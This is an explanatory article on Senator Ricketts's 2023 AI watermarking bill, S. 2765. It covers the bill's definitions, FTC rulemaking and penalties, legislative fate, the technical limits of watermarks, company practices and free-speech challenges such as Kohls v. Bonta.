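# The Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act: Senator Ricketts's 2023 watermarking bill

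## What the bill was and what became of it

The Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act, S. 2765, was a United States Senate bill that would have required a watermark on certain material made with artificial intelligence. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it on 12 September 2023. The Senate sent it to a committee the same day, and it lapsed there when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

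The U.S. Senate's *Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act* was a short bill. Its central rule would have made it unlawful for an "AI-generating entity" to create "covered AI-generated material" without a watermark that met federal standards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, would have had 180 days to write those standards, and the duty to watermark would have begun a year after the FTC issued them. The bill defines both quoted terms but does not define "watermark".

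### What a watermark is

A watermark is a signal placed on or embedded in digital content to show where it came from. Some watermarks are visible. DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022, printed a small row of coloured squares in the corner of its pictures. Viewers can see such a mark without software, but they need to know what it means, and anyone can crop it out.

The text watermark in Anthropic's Claude models is a recent example of a hidden signal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would serve equally well. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Anthropic's system influences the choice among those tokens so that the finished text carries a detectable signature without changing its meaning. Readers see ordinary prose, but a program that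 knows the pattern can test for it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the limitations Anthropic lists include passages that are too short to test and passages that someone has heavily rewritten or mixed with other text.

Metadata, finally, is stored with a file and does not alter the picture or the words. Anthropic attaches provenance information, which records a file's origin and later changes, to images that Claude processes. It uses the format of an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A digital signature in the file confirms that Claude handled it and makes tampering with the record evident. The signature cannot keep the record attached, however, because a screenshot copies the picture without the metadata.

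People differ on whether to call metadata of this kind a watermark. S. 2765 left the question to the FTC, so readers of the bill could not tell whether companies would have to put a visible label on their output, hide a signal in it, attach a signed record, or combine these methods.

### The setting in September 2023

Generative AI reached a mass public with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following autumn Congress could point to a few incidents involving it. In the best known, a fake photograph of the Pentagon shrouded in smoke circulated on social media in May 2023, and share prices fell for a short time before the hoax was exposed. Elkind (2023), in *GOP senator demands federal standard for AI content identification*, a Fox News report on the launch of the bill, wrote that markets "briefly dipped". A photo caption in the same article called this a "tailspin", which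 overstates it. Ricketts's staff noted that physical objects in the image blended into each other, a common flaw in AI images at the time. A careful viewer could have caught it, but the damage came from people who reacted before anyone had looked carefully.

The second piece of evidence concerned text. The press release for the bill, *Ricketts Introduces Bill to Combat Deepfakes, Require Watermarks on A.I.-Generated Content* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2023), cited a June 2023 study in which most people could not tell whether a human or ChatGPT had written a tweet. Participants even found the machine's tweets more convincing. Joyce, in *Nebraska Senator files bill requiring watermarks on AI-generated content*, placed the study in the journal *Science Advances*. The description fits a paper by Giovanni Spitale and colleagues, who tested GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, rather than ChatGPT.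 The error does little harm to the argument, since a newer model's tweets would probably not have been easier to spot. The choice of tweets is more awkward, because they are about the worst case for a hidden text watermark. Anthropic's warning about short passages, three years later, applies directly to them.

Both examples reflected concern about the 2024 presidential election. Ricketts had been talking about the election since the spring, and his main worry was China. In Fox News' *China could use AI deepfake technology to disrupt 2024 election* (2023), an interview from May, he responded to a research firm's report that a pro-Chinese operation had made videos of fake news anchors reciting Beijing's propaganda and spread them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The videos were deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that AI makes or alters so that a person or event falsely appears real.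 Ricketts compared the effort to Soviet propaganda during the Cold War and said there was "absolutely a possibility" of something similar in 2024.

A US watermarking law would not bind an adversary of this kind. Rick Stevens, a professor at Argonne National Laboratory, made this point to senators at an Energy Committee hearing the week before Ricketts introduced the bill, saying that an operator in Russia or China could produce large amounts of unmarked material. Elkind quoted him in the article that announced the bill.

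AI companies had begun to promise watermarks without a law. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One commitment was to develop ways for people to tell when audio or visual content came from AI, through watermarking, provenance information or both. Eight more companies, including Adobe and Nvidia, signed up on 12 September, the day Ricketts introduced his bill. Google had just introduced SynthID, which embeds a hidden watermark in AI-generated images. The White House commitments carried no penalty of their own and did not cover text. Ricketts's bill went further by including text in AI-generated content and having the FTC enforce the duty.

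Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, counted two Senate subcommittee hearings on AI that Tuesday, the day before the first of majority leader Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums for senators. One was in the Judiciary Committee, with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the witnesses. The other was in the Commerce Committee, which received S. 2765 the same day. The official record of the Commerce hearing, the U.S. Senate's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), confirms the date and shows that the subcommittee on consumer protection, product safety and data security held it. The topic was transparency in general, so it was not a hearing on the bill.

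That same day, Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, took a more cautious approach to the same problem. They wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about fraud, scams and deception using generative AI, and asked how far federal agencies had got in developing consensus-based standards (Hickenlooper and Thune, 2023). In the accompanying press release, *Hickenlooper, Thune Urge Federal Action on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2023), they said that consumers should have accessible tools to authenticate audio, video, text and images, and that government, universities and industry still needed to "invest in research and build consensus" on the techniques. If they were right about the state of the field, 180 days was a short time for the FTC to settle a standard that every covered company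 would have to meet.

### Ricketts's case for the bill

Ricketts gave the press almost the same short argument wherever he announced the bill. He began with the amount of media that Americans consume and said that "the threat of weaponized disinformation confusing and dividing Americans is real". He said deepfakes "can ruin lives, impact markets, and even influence elections". The Pentagon image was the example for markets. His remedy was a required watermark, which he said would give the public "a tool to understand what is real and what is made-up".

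That last claim overstates what watermarking can do. A watermark can show a viewer that AI made a picture, but a picture without one may be a genuine photograph or may come from someone who ignored the rule. AI-made content is also not necessarily false, since a company can use AI to illustrate a true story.

The release from Senator Pete Ricketts's office also differs from the bill. It described guidelines for AI-generated materials "for profit" and listed political advertising among the subjects of enforcement. The filed text does not limit the duty to material made for profit, and it does not mention political advertising. The release, and the news reports that repeated it, therefore made the bill seem narrower and more concerned with elections than it was. The FTC might have covered political advertising through its own criteria for covered material, but the bill did not instruct it to.

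The mandate was a change of emphasis for Ricketts. In the May interview he had put public education first, by which he meant "education for our own people about how they have to look at media". He suggested that the federal government could work with universities on a template for teaching people to think critically about what they see, and said he had been in touch with AI experts at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and elsewhere. He was wary of a federal AI office, saying "I'm always very careful about creating more government bureaucracy", and thought existing bodies could probably handle the matter. S. 2765 was fairly consistent with that view, since it created no new agency and gave the work to the FTC, which was to consult the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Communications Commission. But the bill placed a legal duty on whoever produced the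 material instead of advising viewers, and it did not provide for the education he had called key four months earlier.

Ricketts was concerned about intellectual property as well as deepfakes. In the podcast interview *Balancing AI Advancements With Public Safety and Transparency with Senator Pete Ricketts*, he and Puri discussed the watermarking bill, intellectual property and the need for careful regulation of a technology with great potential. His interest in intellectual property helps to explain why the bill also covers artwork, songs and news that a producer represents as original, which has little to do with impersonation.

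### The legislative record

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate gives it a number and the presiding officer refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides whether it gets any further attention, and most bills never leave committee. If the chair takes up the bill, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to report it (send it back to the full Senate). A reported bill goes on a calendar. The majority leader can then bring it up for debate, or any senator can ask for unanimous consent to pass it at once, which a single objection blocks. The House of Representatives must pass the same text and the president must sign it. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress, because unfinished bills expire when it ends and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

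The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, S. 2770, another deepfake bill introduced the same day, shows how the later stages work. It targeted deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it with three colleagues. The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) names them as Josh Hawley, Christopher Coons and Susan Collins. Ricketts joined later, and LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) lists him among the sponsors. The bill went to the Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired. On 15 May 2024 the committee reported it with a substitute text, and it went on the Senate calendar.

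On 31 July 2024, with fewer than 100 days to the election, Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass it. Deb Fischer, Nebraska's senior senator and a Republican like Ricketts, blocked the request, objecting that the bill was overly broad and that its vague terms would chill protected speech. The exchange is in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024). Ricketts had put his name to the bill Fischer blocked, and a critic could have raised the same objections to his watermark bill.

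S. 2765 never advanced beyond referral to committee. LegiScan's *Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act* (2023) lists one sponsor and a single action, on 12 September 2023, when the Senate read the bill twice, a formality, and referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. LegiList's *Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act* (2023), which covers the period past the end of the Congress, lists the same referral as the latest action and shows no cosponsors, amendments or related bills. There is no sign of an identical bill in the House. AGORA's *Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act* (2023), an entry in a public archive of AI laws and proposals, marks the bill as "now defunct".

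Klobuchar said on the floor on 31 July 2024 that Commerce had approved several AI bills that day with support from both parties, but S. 2765 remained in committee. No public explanation is on record. Ricketts was a new senator from the minority party and had no cosponsors, but that is probably only part of the reason. The rival AI Labeling Act, which Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced in July 2023, had a Republican cosponsor in John Kennedy of Louisiana and, from November, a companion bill in the House. LegiScan's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023) shows that it was also left pending in Commerce, with no Senate action after referral. Support from both parties was evidently not enough to move a general labelling requirement through the committee in that Congress.

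S. 2765 expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Ricketts does not appear to have reintroduced it by December 2026. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Pete Ricketts wins Nebraska 2026 Senate election, CBS News projects* that he held his seat in November 2026 against the independent Dan Osborn, so he still could. A new version would need a new number and would start again with referral to a committee.

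## What had to be marked, by whom, and how the FTC would enforce it

Apart from its title, S. 2765 has one section in three parts. The first requires watermarking and sets the deadlines, the second gives enforcement to the FTC, and the third defines four terms. The watermarking requirement is a single sentence, so its scope depends almost entirely on the definitions.

### A mistake in the central definition

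The U.S. Senate text defines "AI-generated material" as "artificial intelligence technology that can produce various types of content", including text, images, audio and synthetic data. That describes a system such as ChatGPT rather than the essays and pictures it produces, which are what Ricketts wanted to mark. This is almost certainly a drafting error, because elsewhere the bill treats AI-generated material as output that can impersonate a person or pass as an original song.

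The error also changes who has the duty if the bill is read literally. The bill defines an "AI-generating entity" as one that "generates, creates, or otherwise produces AI-generated material". If the material is the technology, the entity is the company that builds the system, and someone who uses the system to fake a voice has no duty. A court would probably have read "AI-generated material" as meaning output, because the rest of the bill makes no sense under the literal reading. But a company facing penalties could have argued for the literal reading, and Congress could have prevented this by changing a few words.

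California Assembly Member Evan Low introduced AB 3050 on 16 February 2024. Its definitions closely resemble those of S. 2765, including the phrase "generates, creates, or otherwise produces" and the examples of artwork, songs and news media, though this does not prove that Low's office worked from Ricketts's text. The two bills differ on the central point, which is how they define the material covered. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3050* (2024) defines it as "content that is produced by AI technology". It also defines artificial intelligence, which S. 2765 does not.

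AB 3050 was more specific in other ways. California's Department of Technology would have written the standards, which had to require at least provenance information in the watermark. An entity that broke the law would have paid a civil penalty of $250 to $500. A separate clause would have made anyone who created a deepfake of a person without permission liable for that person's actual damages. The bill got no further than S. 2765. CalMatters' *AB 3050* (2024) lists it as failed, with a referral to two committees on 21 March 2024 as its last action.

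Neither bill lists video as a type of content, which is odd for bills aimed at deepfakes. But both lists are open-ended, and the FTC could reasonably have treated a video as images with audio.

### Developer, user or both

Even with the definition corrected, it is unclear who must apply the watermark. When a person types a prompt and a company's servers return a picture, both the person and the company could be said to have produced it.

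Senator Pete Ricketts's office wrote in its press release that "A.I. generating companies" would have a year to comply, which suggests that his staff had providers in mind, the companies that make AI systems available to others. That reading is also the practical one for hidden watermarks, since the provider controls the software that would embed them. It works less well for models that anyone can download. A person can run such a model at home without the developer's involvement, and if the duty falls only on the developer, nobody has to mark the output.

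The bill's wording gives some support to the other reading. One test for covered material is how the entity that produced it represents it, and users are usually the ones who present a picture or song to the public. If the duty fell on both providers and users, a user could break the law just by generating material with a service whose provider had left out the watermark.

It is also unclear whether "entity" includes a private individual. S. 2765 puts the duty on an entity but applies the penalties to "any person" who violates it. AB 3050 refers to an "entity or individual" in its deepfake clause but only to an entity in its watermark clause, as if the two were different. Later drafters avoided the problem by naming the party they meant. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Schatz, sets requirements for "providers" of generative AI systems.

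### Three routes to "covered" material

AGORA heads its copy of the U.S. Senate bill with a summary under which "all AI-generated materials" need a watermark. The text is narrower. AI output needs one only if it meets at least one of three tests:

- It impersonates a specific individual or group of individuals.
- The entity that produced it represents it as original material, "including with respect to artwork, songs, or news media".
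- It meets criteria that the FTC may establish.

The third test could have made the other two redundant, because the bill sets no limit on the criteria and the FTC could have extended the duty to nearly all AI output. The bill also sets no deadline for the criteria, so the FTC could have issued none.

The second test does not fit the watermarking duty. The bill makes it unlawful to *create* covered material without a watermark, but whether material is represented as original depends on what its producer says about it, perhaps much later. Suppose a designer generates a picture in January for her own amusement and sells it in June as her original work. The picture was not covered in January, so she had no duty to mark it, and by the time it met the test in June she was no longer creating anything. Either she broke no law, or her sales pitch in June made her conduct in January unlawful. A cautious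 provider would have marked everything because it could not know what customers would later claim. Ricketts may have wanted that result, but the text does not require it.

"Original" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a human made the work, or only that nobody copied it. A shop that advertises "original AI artwork" tells customers that the work is AI-made, but still represents it as original.

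### The definitions applied to cases

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision, describes how the calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. An acquaintance received $150 for turning it into audio with software from Eleven Labs. A calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, added a closing sentence about how to opt out and placed 9,581 calls.

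The recording impersonated a specific individual, so it easily passes the first test. Identifying the AI-generating entity is harder. The acquaintance, a street magician named Paul Carpenter, is the most natural candidate because he operated the software. He said he was surprised to learn how Kramer had used the audio, and the Associated Press' *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024) quotes him as saying, "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it." Eleven Labs is the candidate if the duty falls on providers. Kramer planned the deception and chose its targets, but he would have owed a watermark only if commissioning a recording counts as "otherwise" producing it. Voice Broadcasting would have had no duty for passing the audio on.

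The FCC had an easier task because the law it used, on misleading caller ID, applies to whoever causes the false number to appear. It fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of all the charges he faced there, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

The bill does not define "impersonates", so it is unclear whether an AI-made parody of a politician would have needed a watermark. The word can mean trying to pass as someone, or it can have the broader everyday meaning of mimicking them, as a comedian does with a president without fooling anyone. Under the broader meaning, the parody would have needed a watermark however obvious the joke, because the bill has no exemption for satire.

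The meaning of impersonation also determines whether the bill covers a film studio that generates a digital double of a consenting, paid actor. The double is meant to look exactly like a specific person. Consent would matter if impersonation implies deceit, but the bill does not mention consent. AB 3050, by contrast, limited its deepfake damages to likenesses used without permission. Someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a clone of their own voice would face similar uncertainty.

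If a musician generates a song with an online service and sells it as their own work, the second test applies to the musician but not to the service, which has made no claim about the song. On the provider-only reading, the duty therefore does not cover that song, even though songs are among the few products the bill names as examples. If the service advertises its output as "original music", however, the duty covers every song it produces.

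The two examples in the press release fit the bill's text worst of all. The fake Pentagon photograph showed a building and did not impersonate anyone. It might pass the second test as supposed news, but only if the person who made it, and not just those who shared it later, presented it as genuine. The machine-written tweets did not imitate any particular person either, and "a specific individual or group of individuals" is hard to read as meaning people in general. Unless the FTC had added criteria for realistic images of events and for text that reads as human, Ricketts's office could not have been sure that the bill covered the incidents cited to support it.

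### How the FTC would have written the standards

For the standards due within 180 days, the bill chose the quicker of two procedures for making rules.

Section 553 of title 5 of the US Code sets out that procedure, which most federal agencies use. Under the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone interested, considers them, and issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The agency must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

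When the FTC makes rules under its general power to define unfair or deceptive practices, it must follow a heavier procedure that Congress imposed in 1975 and added to in 1980. The FTC (2025), in a memo on its powers, notes that it must first have reason to believe the practice is prevalent and must offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, lists many more steps, including an advance notice to the public and to Congress, two rounds of economic analysis, a staff report, a recommended decision from the hearing officer, and at least 60 days for comment on the report and recommended decision.

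Seven rules that the FTC made under the heavier procedure took 5.57 years on average. Twelve that it made under section 553, each with special permission from Congress, took 287 days on average, with a median of 190. Five took less than 180 days, so the bill's deadline was not impossible. But Lubbers counted from the published proposal, while the bill's deadline ran from enactment, before the FTC had drafted anything or consulted anyone. In the closest precedent, from the 1990s, Congress told the FTC to consult other agencies and then write labelling rules for alternative fuels and vehicles, and the final rule came 375 days after the proposal. Watermarks would probably have been a harder subject than fuel labels, since the FTC would have had to choose among methods that were still developing.

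The bill provides no fallback standard if the FTC misses the deadline. Companies would have had one year to prepare from the day the standards came out, so any delay would have postponed the duty by the same amount. That year applies only to the start of the duty, so if the FTC had later added criteria for covered material, producers of the newly covered material might have had only the 30 days that section 553 guarantees.

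### The timetable

If the bill had become law on 12 September 2023, the day Ricketts introduced it, the FTC's standards would have been due by 10 March 2024. If the FTC had issued them that day, the duty to watermark would have begun on 10 March 2025, four months after the presidential election of 5 November 2024. For the duty to be in force by election day, the FTC would have had to issue the standards by 5 November 2023, less than eight weeks after the bill's introduction.

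Even this schedule assumes that the FTC would have acted on time. If it had published its proposal on the day of enactment and then taken its average of 287 days, the duty would have begun in late June 2025. At the average pace of the heavier procedure, the standards themselves would not have appeared until April 2029. Ricketts's choice of section 553 would therefore have saved years, but on any realistic schedule the duty would have begun too late to protect the election he had been warning about.

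### Penalties and the limits of FTC power

An ordinary unfair or deceptive practice seldom leads to a fine the first time. The FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and penalties follow only if the company violates it. S. 2765 would have skipped that step by treating a missing watermark as a violation of a rule under section 18(a)(1)(B) of the FTC Act, which the FTC uses to define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. Violating such a rule can bring civil penalties without a prior order. The FTC also would not have needed to show that anyone was misled, only that the material was covered and lacked a proper watermark.

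To obtain penalties, the FTC would still have had to prove the producer's knowledge. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018) requires either actual knowledge that the rule prohibits the act or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A large AI company could hardly deny knowing about a federal watermark standard, but a teenager with a voice-cloning app might plausibly do so. The FTC would have had to sue for the penalty in a federal district court, which would set the amount. It would not have had to prove knowledge to seek compensation for consumers harmed by a violation.

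The maximum penalty rose to $50,120 per violation in January 2023, according to the FTC's announcement. eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) lists the current maximum as $53,088, set in January 2025. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown left agencies without the October 2025 inflation data needed to calculate it, according to a Federal Register notice (2026).

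S. 2765 does not define what counts as one violation, but since the offence is creating material without a watermark, each item could be a separate violation. If so, the producer of a thousand unmarked images would have faced a theoretical maximum penalty of just over $50 million in 2023. AB 3050's maximum penalty of $500 was about a hundredth of the federal maximum for one violation.

The bill gave the FTC "the same jurisdiction" that it has under the FTC Act. That jurisdiction excludes banks, federal credit unions, and common carriers, such as telephone companies, when they act as carriers. It covers a corporation only if the corporation operates for its own profit or that of its members, so a charity or nonprofit research institute that released an image generator would probably have been exempt. The practice must also be in or affecting commerce, which excludes much of what people make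 for fun. The FTC can act on foreign commerce that causes reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States, although collecting a penalty from a foreign company with no American assets could be difficult.

### The text and its publicity

The press release fairly described the one-year compliance period and the first two tests for covered material, but it differed from the bill on several other points.

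| Subject | Press release | Bill text |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the mark | "Digital watermark" | "Watermark", with no definition |
| Who sets the standards | Four agencies working together | The FTC, in consultation with the other three |
| Who must comply | "A.I. generating companies" | Any "AI-generating entity" |
| Commercial purpose | Materials "for profit" | No such condition |
| Political advertising | An example of what the guidelines would cover | No mention |

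The phrase "for profit" did not accurately describe the bill's text, but it was partly right about the bill's effect, because the FTC's authority over corporations is mostly limited to those that operate for profit. Since that limit applies to the company rather than the material, a commercial provider that let people generate images for free would still have had to mark the covered ones.

Political advertising is the more serious discrepancy. Even if the FTC had written criteria that covered it, the agency might have had no power to enforce them. Mary Engle, then an associate director at the FTC, said in WGBH's *Why don't Truth in Advertising laws apply to political ads* (2019) that the agency can regulate only practices in commerce and has no jurisdiction over activities the First Amendment fully protects, including political advertisements. S. 2765 did not expand the agency's jurisdiction,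 so that limit would still have applied. The FTC might still have been able to act against a company that sold AI-generated advertisements to a campaign, because the sale is a commercial transaction. Acting against a campaign that made its own would have been much harder, although readers of the release would have expected the bill to cover the campaign's advertising.

### What the text leaves out

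The bill did not define "watermark", but the FTC could have made up for that when it wrote the standards. Other omissions were outside that task, and Congress would have had to address most of them.

The duty ends once the material has been watermarked. The bill does not forbid removing the watermark later or require social media platforms to look for watermarks, preserve them or show them to users. Someone who downloaded a properly watermarked deepfake, cropped out the watermark and posted it would not violate the bill, unless a court decided that editing the file produced new AI-generated material.

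The bill also had no exemptions and no size threshold. Film-makers, satirists, and security researchers who clone a voice to test a bank's defences would have had the same duty as a fraudster, and a two-employee start-up would have had the same duty as Google. The FTC could have eased that duty by accepting unobtrusive marks, but the bill gave it no express power to exempt anyone.

S. 2765 leaves enforcement to the FTC, so a person whose face or voice appears in an unmarked deepfake could not have sued under it. California's AB 3050 would have let that person recover damages. The federal bill also has no preemption clause, which would override state law on the same subject. If both bills had passed, a company might have had to meet one watermark standard from the FTC and another from California's Department of Technology.

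## Would a watermark mandate have worked, and would it have been lawful?

Reporters covered the launch of S. 2765 and bill trackers listed it, but no trade association, civil liberties group or legal scholar appears to have published a statement for or against it by name. Ricketts told the television station KETV that the bill would not stifle innovation and was only about transparency, according to a brief online summary, Sumability's *Ricketts proposes bill to watermark AI content for transparency*.

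Groups with a direct interest, including the technology trade associations BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council and the human rights group WITNESS, testified at the Commerce subcommittee's transparency hearing on the day Ricketts introduced the bill (Justin Hendrix, *Transcript: Senate Hearing on The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Critics have raised three main objections to watermark mandates in general, which apply to S. 2765 to different degrees.

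### Foreign and openly released models

At the hearing on 7 September 2023, Senator Angus King of Maine asked how close the technology was. Rick Stevens, the Argonne professor who warned senators about unmarked material from Russia or China, replied, "We know how to do it." He said the remaining work was to get companies to agree on a common method and to work out how to enforce it. The exchange appears in a press release from King's office, *With Increasing Misinformation Online, King Suggests that Americans Need Clear Labeling* (2023).

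When King asked whether Congress could require labels, Stevens called that approach flawed. He said there would eventually be hundreds or thousands of AI generators, and US law would not bind the makers of the many open (freely downloadable) models produced abroad. Some of the unmarked output might therefore pass as genuine. Stevens concluded that people would have to authenticate real recordings at their source, which S. 2765 did not provide for.

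Open models raise the same difficulty inside the United States. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study of laws and bills on labelling AI content, says that users can trivially remove every existing watermark for open models and that a lasting one may not be feasible.

Partial marking could make matters worse. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, predicts in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that people will assume unmarked content was not made with AI, which would make fakes from anyone who avoids the rule more believable. The prediction is plausible, but FIRE cites no study of how viewers react.

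The best reply is that many people who cause harm use whatever tool is convenient. Paul Carpenter made the fake Biden recording with a commercial service. A hidden watermark would not have warned the voters who answered, but it could have helped investigators trace the recording if it had survived the phone call. Marking the main commercial systems would catch cases like this one, even if it missed recordings made by foreign governments.

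The reply is most convincing for songs and artwork that someone represents as original, since a person passing off a generated song probably has little reason to look for a foreign model. It is weaker for impersonation, because the most determined deceivers have the most reason to avoid marked tools. It fails for Chinese propaganda, Ricketts's main worry. The FTC could not have fixed this through its own criteria, which would have changed what material the bill covered without extending the agency's reach abroad.

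### Technical limits

S. 2765 would have required a watermark on every covered item. But no known method can mark every output, ordinary editing can destroy a mark, and a hidden mark is useless to anyone without a program to detect it. If so, companies could not always have complied, and the public would often have gained nothing even when they did.

A hidden text watermark needs some freedom in the choice of words. Fábrega and colleagues give the example of a request for the opening sentence of *Moby Dick*, which leaves no such freedom because it has only one correct answer. Text watermarks can also typically carry only a few bits of information, so a rule that required the date, time and name of the model in every mark would exclude them.

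A watermark that survives one kind of edit may not survive another, and making it more durable tends to damage the content. According to the study, the most durable visible watermark would cover the whole picture. Most watermarks can also be forged, so a company's mark on an offensive image does not prove that the company's system made it.

The study shows how little of this has reached legislation. Fábrega and colleagues searched official sources and legislative trackers for documents published between January 2022 and 3 January 2025. They found 43 legislative documents: 32 from 18 US states, ten federal bills including S. 2765, and the EU's AI Act. Seven had become law. Two researchers coded the documents, which means that they labelled passages by theme, and developed their list of labels as they read. Their agreement score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then compared the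 documents on six points:

- what content the document covers
- which uses of AI it applies to
- who must do what
- which kinds of disclosure are acceptable
- what properties the disclosure must have
- what happens to violators

Twenty-six documents put the duty to disclose on users of AI tools, often in election advertising, and 14 put it on providers. Ten directed government agencies to develop standards, and seven prohibited the removal of disclosures. Some did more than one of these. Every bill that put the duty on providers set broad requirements for their output, whereas computer scientists usually specify what a model must do when conditions allow a watermark.

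Fábrega and colleagues classify California's AB 3050 as combining a provider duty with government standards. S. 2765 has the same structure, so the classification also fits it if "AI-generating entity" means the provider. They also note that AB 3050's version of that term is broader than their term "model provider", which supports the view that the wording could cover users.

Five bills used "watermark" without defining or explaining it, as S. 2765 did. Of the 14 bills that required some form of hidden disclosure, 12 would, read literally, have allowed a mark that nobody could detect. Only two, both from California, mentioned that someone would have to detect the disclosure, and AB 3050 was not one of them.

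Defenders of S. 2765 can reply that such detail does not belong in a statute and that the bill left it to the FTC. The study partly supports this, suggesting that legislators might acknowledge technical properties in general terms and leave the specifics to a standards agency. The FTC could have accepted signed metadata or a visible label wherever a hidden mark was impossible, and required marks that a public tool can read. But the FTC would then have been making policy decisions as well as engineering ones. Fábrega and colleagues argue that lawmakers should give guidance on trade-offs, such as the one between durability and quality, and S. 2765 gave none.

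The bill's text also limits this reply, because the FTC's criteria could only add to the covered material. If the agency found that some impersonations in short text could not be marked reliably, it could have relaxed the standard for them but not exempted them. Pictures, audio and songs would have been easier to mark because they offer more room for a signal. News articles that a producer represents as original are a harder case, since editors routinely rewrite drafts and may accidentally erase the mark. For material covered only by the FTC's criteria, the agency could have avoided the problem by choosing content that companies can mark.

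The rule would have been easier to enforce against providers than against users. The FTC could have shown that a provider was breaking it by using the provider's service and checking the output for a watermark. To act against a user, it would have had to prove that an unmarked picture or text came from AI, which no method can do with certainty.

### What companies do now

Voluntary use of watermarks grew slowly. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed hidden watermarks: Google (for text, images and audio), Meta (for images) and Amazon. Of the three, only Amazon offered a public detector. Several companies put visible marks on some images, such as Snapchat's small ghost icon.

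OpenAI built a text watermark for ChatGPT but decided not to release it. Its stated concerns included false positives, easy removal, and stigma for people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. In a survey, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that disclosure probably conflicts with providers' commercial interests, so widespread adoption may need outside pressure. This is a better argument for a mandate than any Ricketts made at the bill's launch.

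Anthropic introduced its text watermark in August 2026 to comply with EU law. Masnick, Beadon and colleagues write in *deepfakes*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that many people were upset about it and that Google appears to have been doing something similar with Gemini already. Masnick argues that the watermark will mostly burden people who use the tools properly. Lex Academic's *The Stamp of Shame* calls the mark "irremovable", but in the description it quotes, Anthropic says only that the mark may persist through "some editing". Anthropic applies the watermark at the model level, so its customers do not have to do anything.

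### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Critics of mandatory watermarks argue that a watermark is a statement, that the government may compel statements only in narrow circumstances, and that a general rule for AI output falls outside those circumstances. If so, the rule would have to pass a demanding test, and critics expect a broad rule to fail. The strictest version, strict scrutiny, requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

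The main exception is for commerce. Under the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, the government may require sellers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information to prevent deception. A federal appeals court relied on this test to allow mandatory country-of-origin labels on meat. Even an accurate label must not be unduly burdensome, and another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected a warning that would have taken up 20% of an advertisement.

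FIRE argues that this exception does not permit blanket requirements to disclose AI use, and that compelled speech is suspect even when it is "just metadata". It testified against Washington's HB 1170, which would have required providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. It objected that the bill burdened a wide range of speech without addressing a particular problem.

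*Kohls v. Bonta* tested a different kind of law, California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI-made or altered media about elections. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire, posted a mock campaign video, labelled as parody, in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed AB 2839 in September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

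Judge John Mendez ruled for Kohls and two other plaintiffs on 29 August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) accepts that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cites the fake Biden calls. But AB 2839 penalised fakes that could harm a candidate and not flattering ones, and it let almost any recipient sue. The state also had not shown that fact-checking or existing laws such as defamation would be inadequate. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but Mendez wrote that such a disclaimer "would kill the joke", and the required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen.

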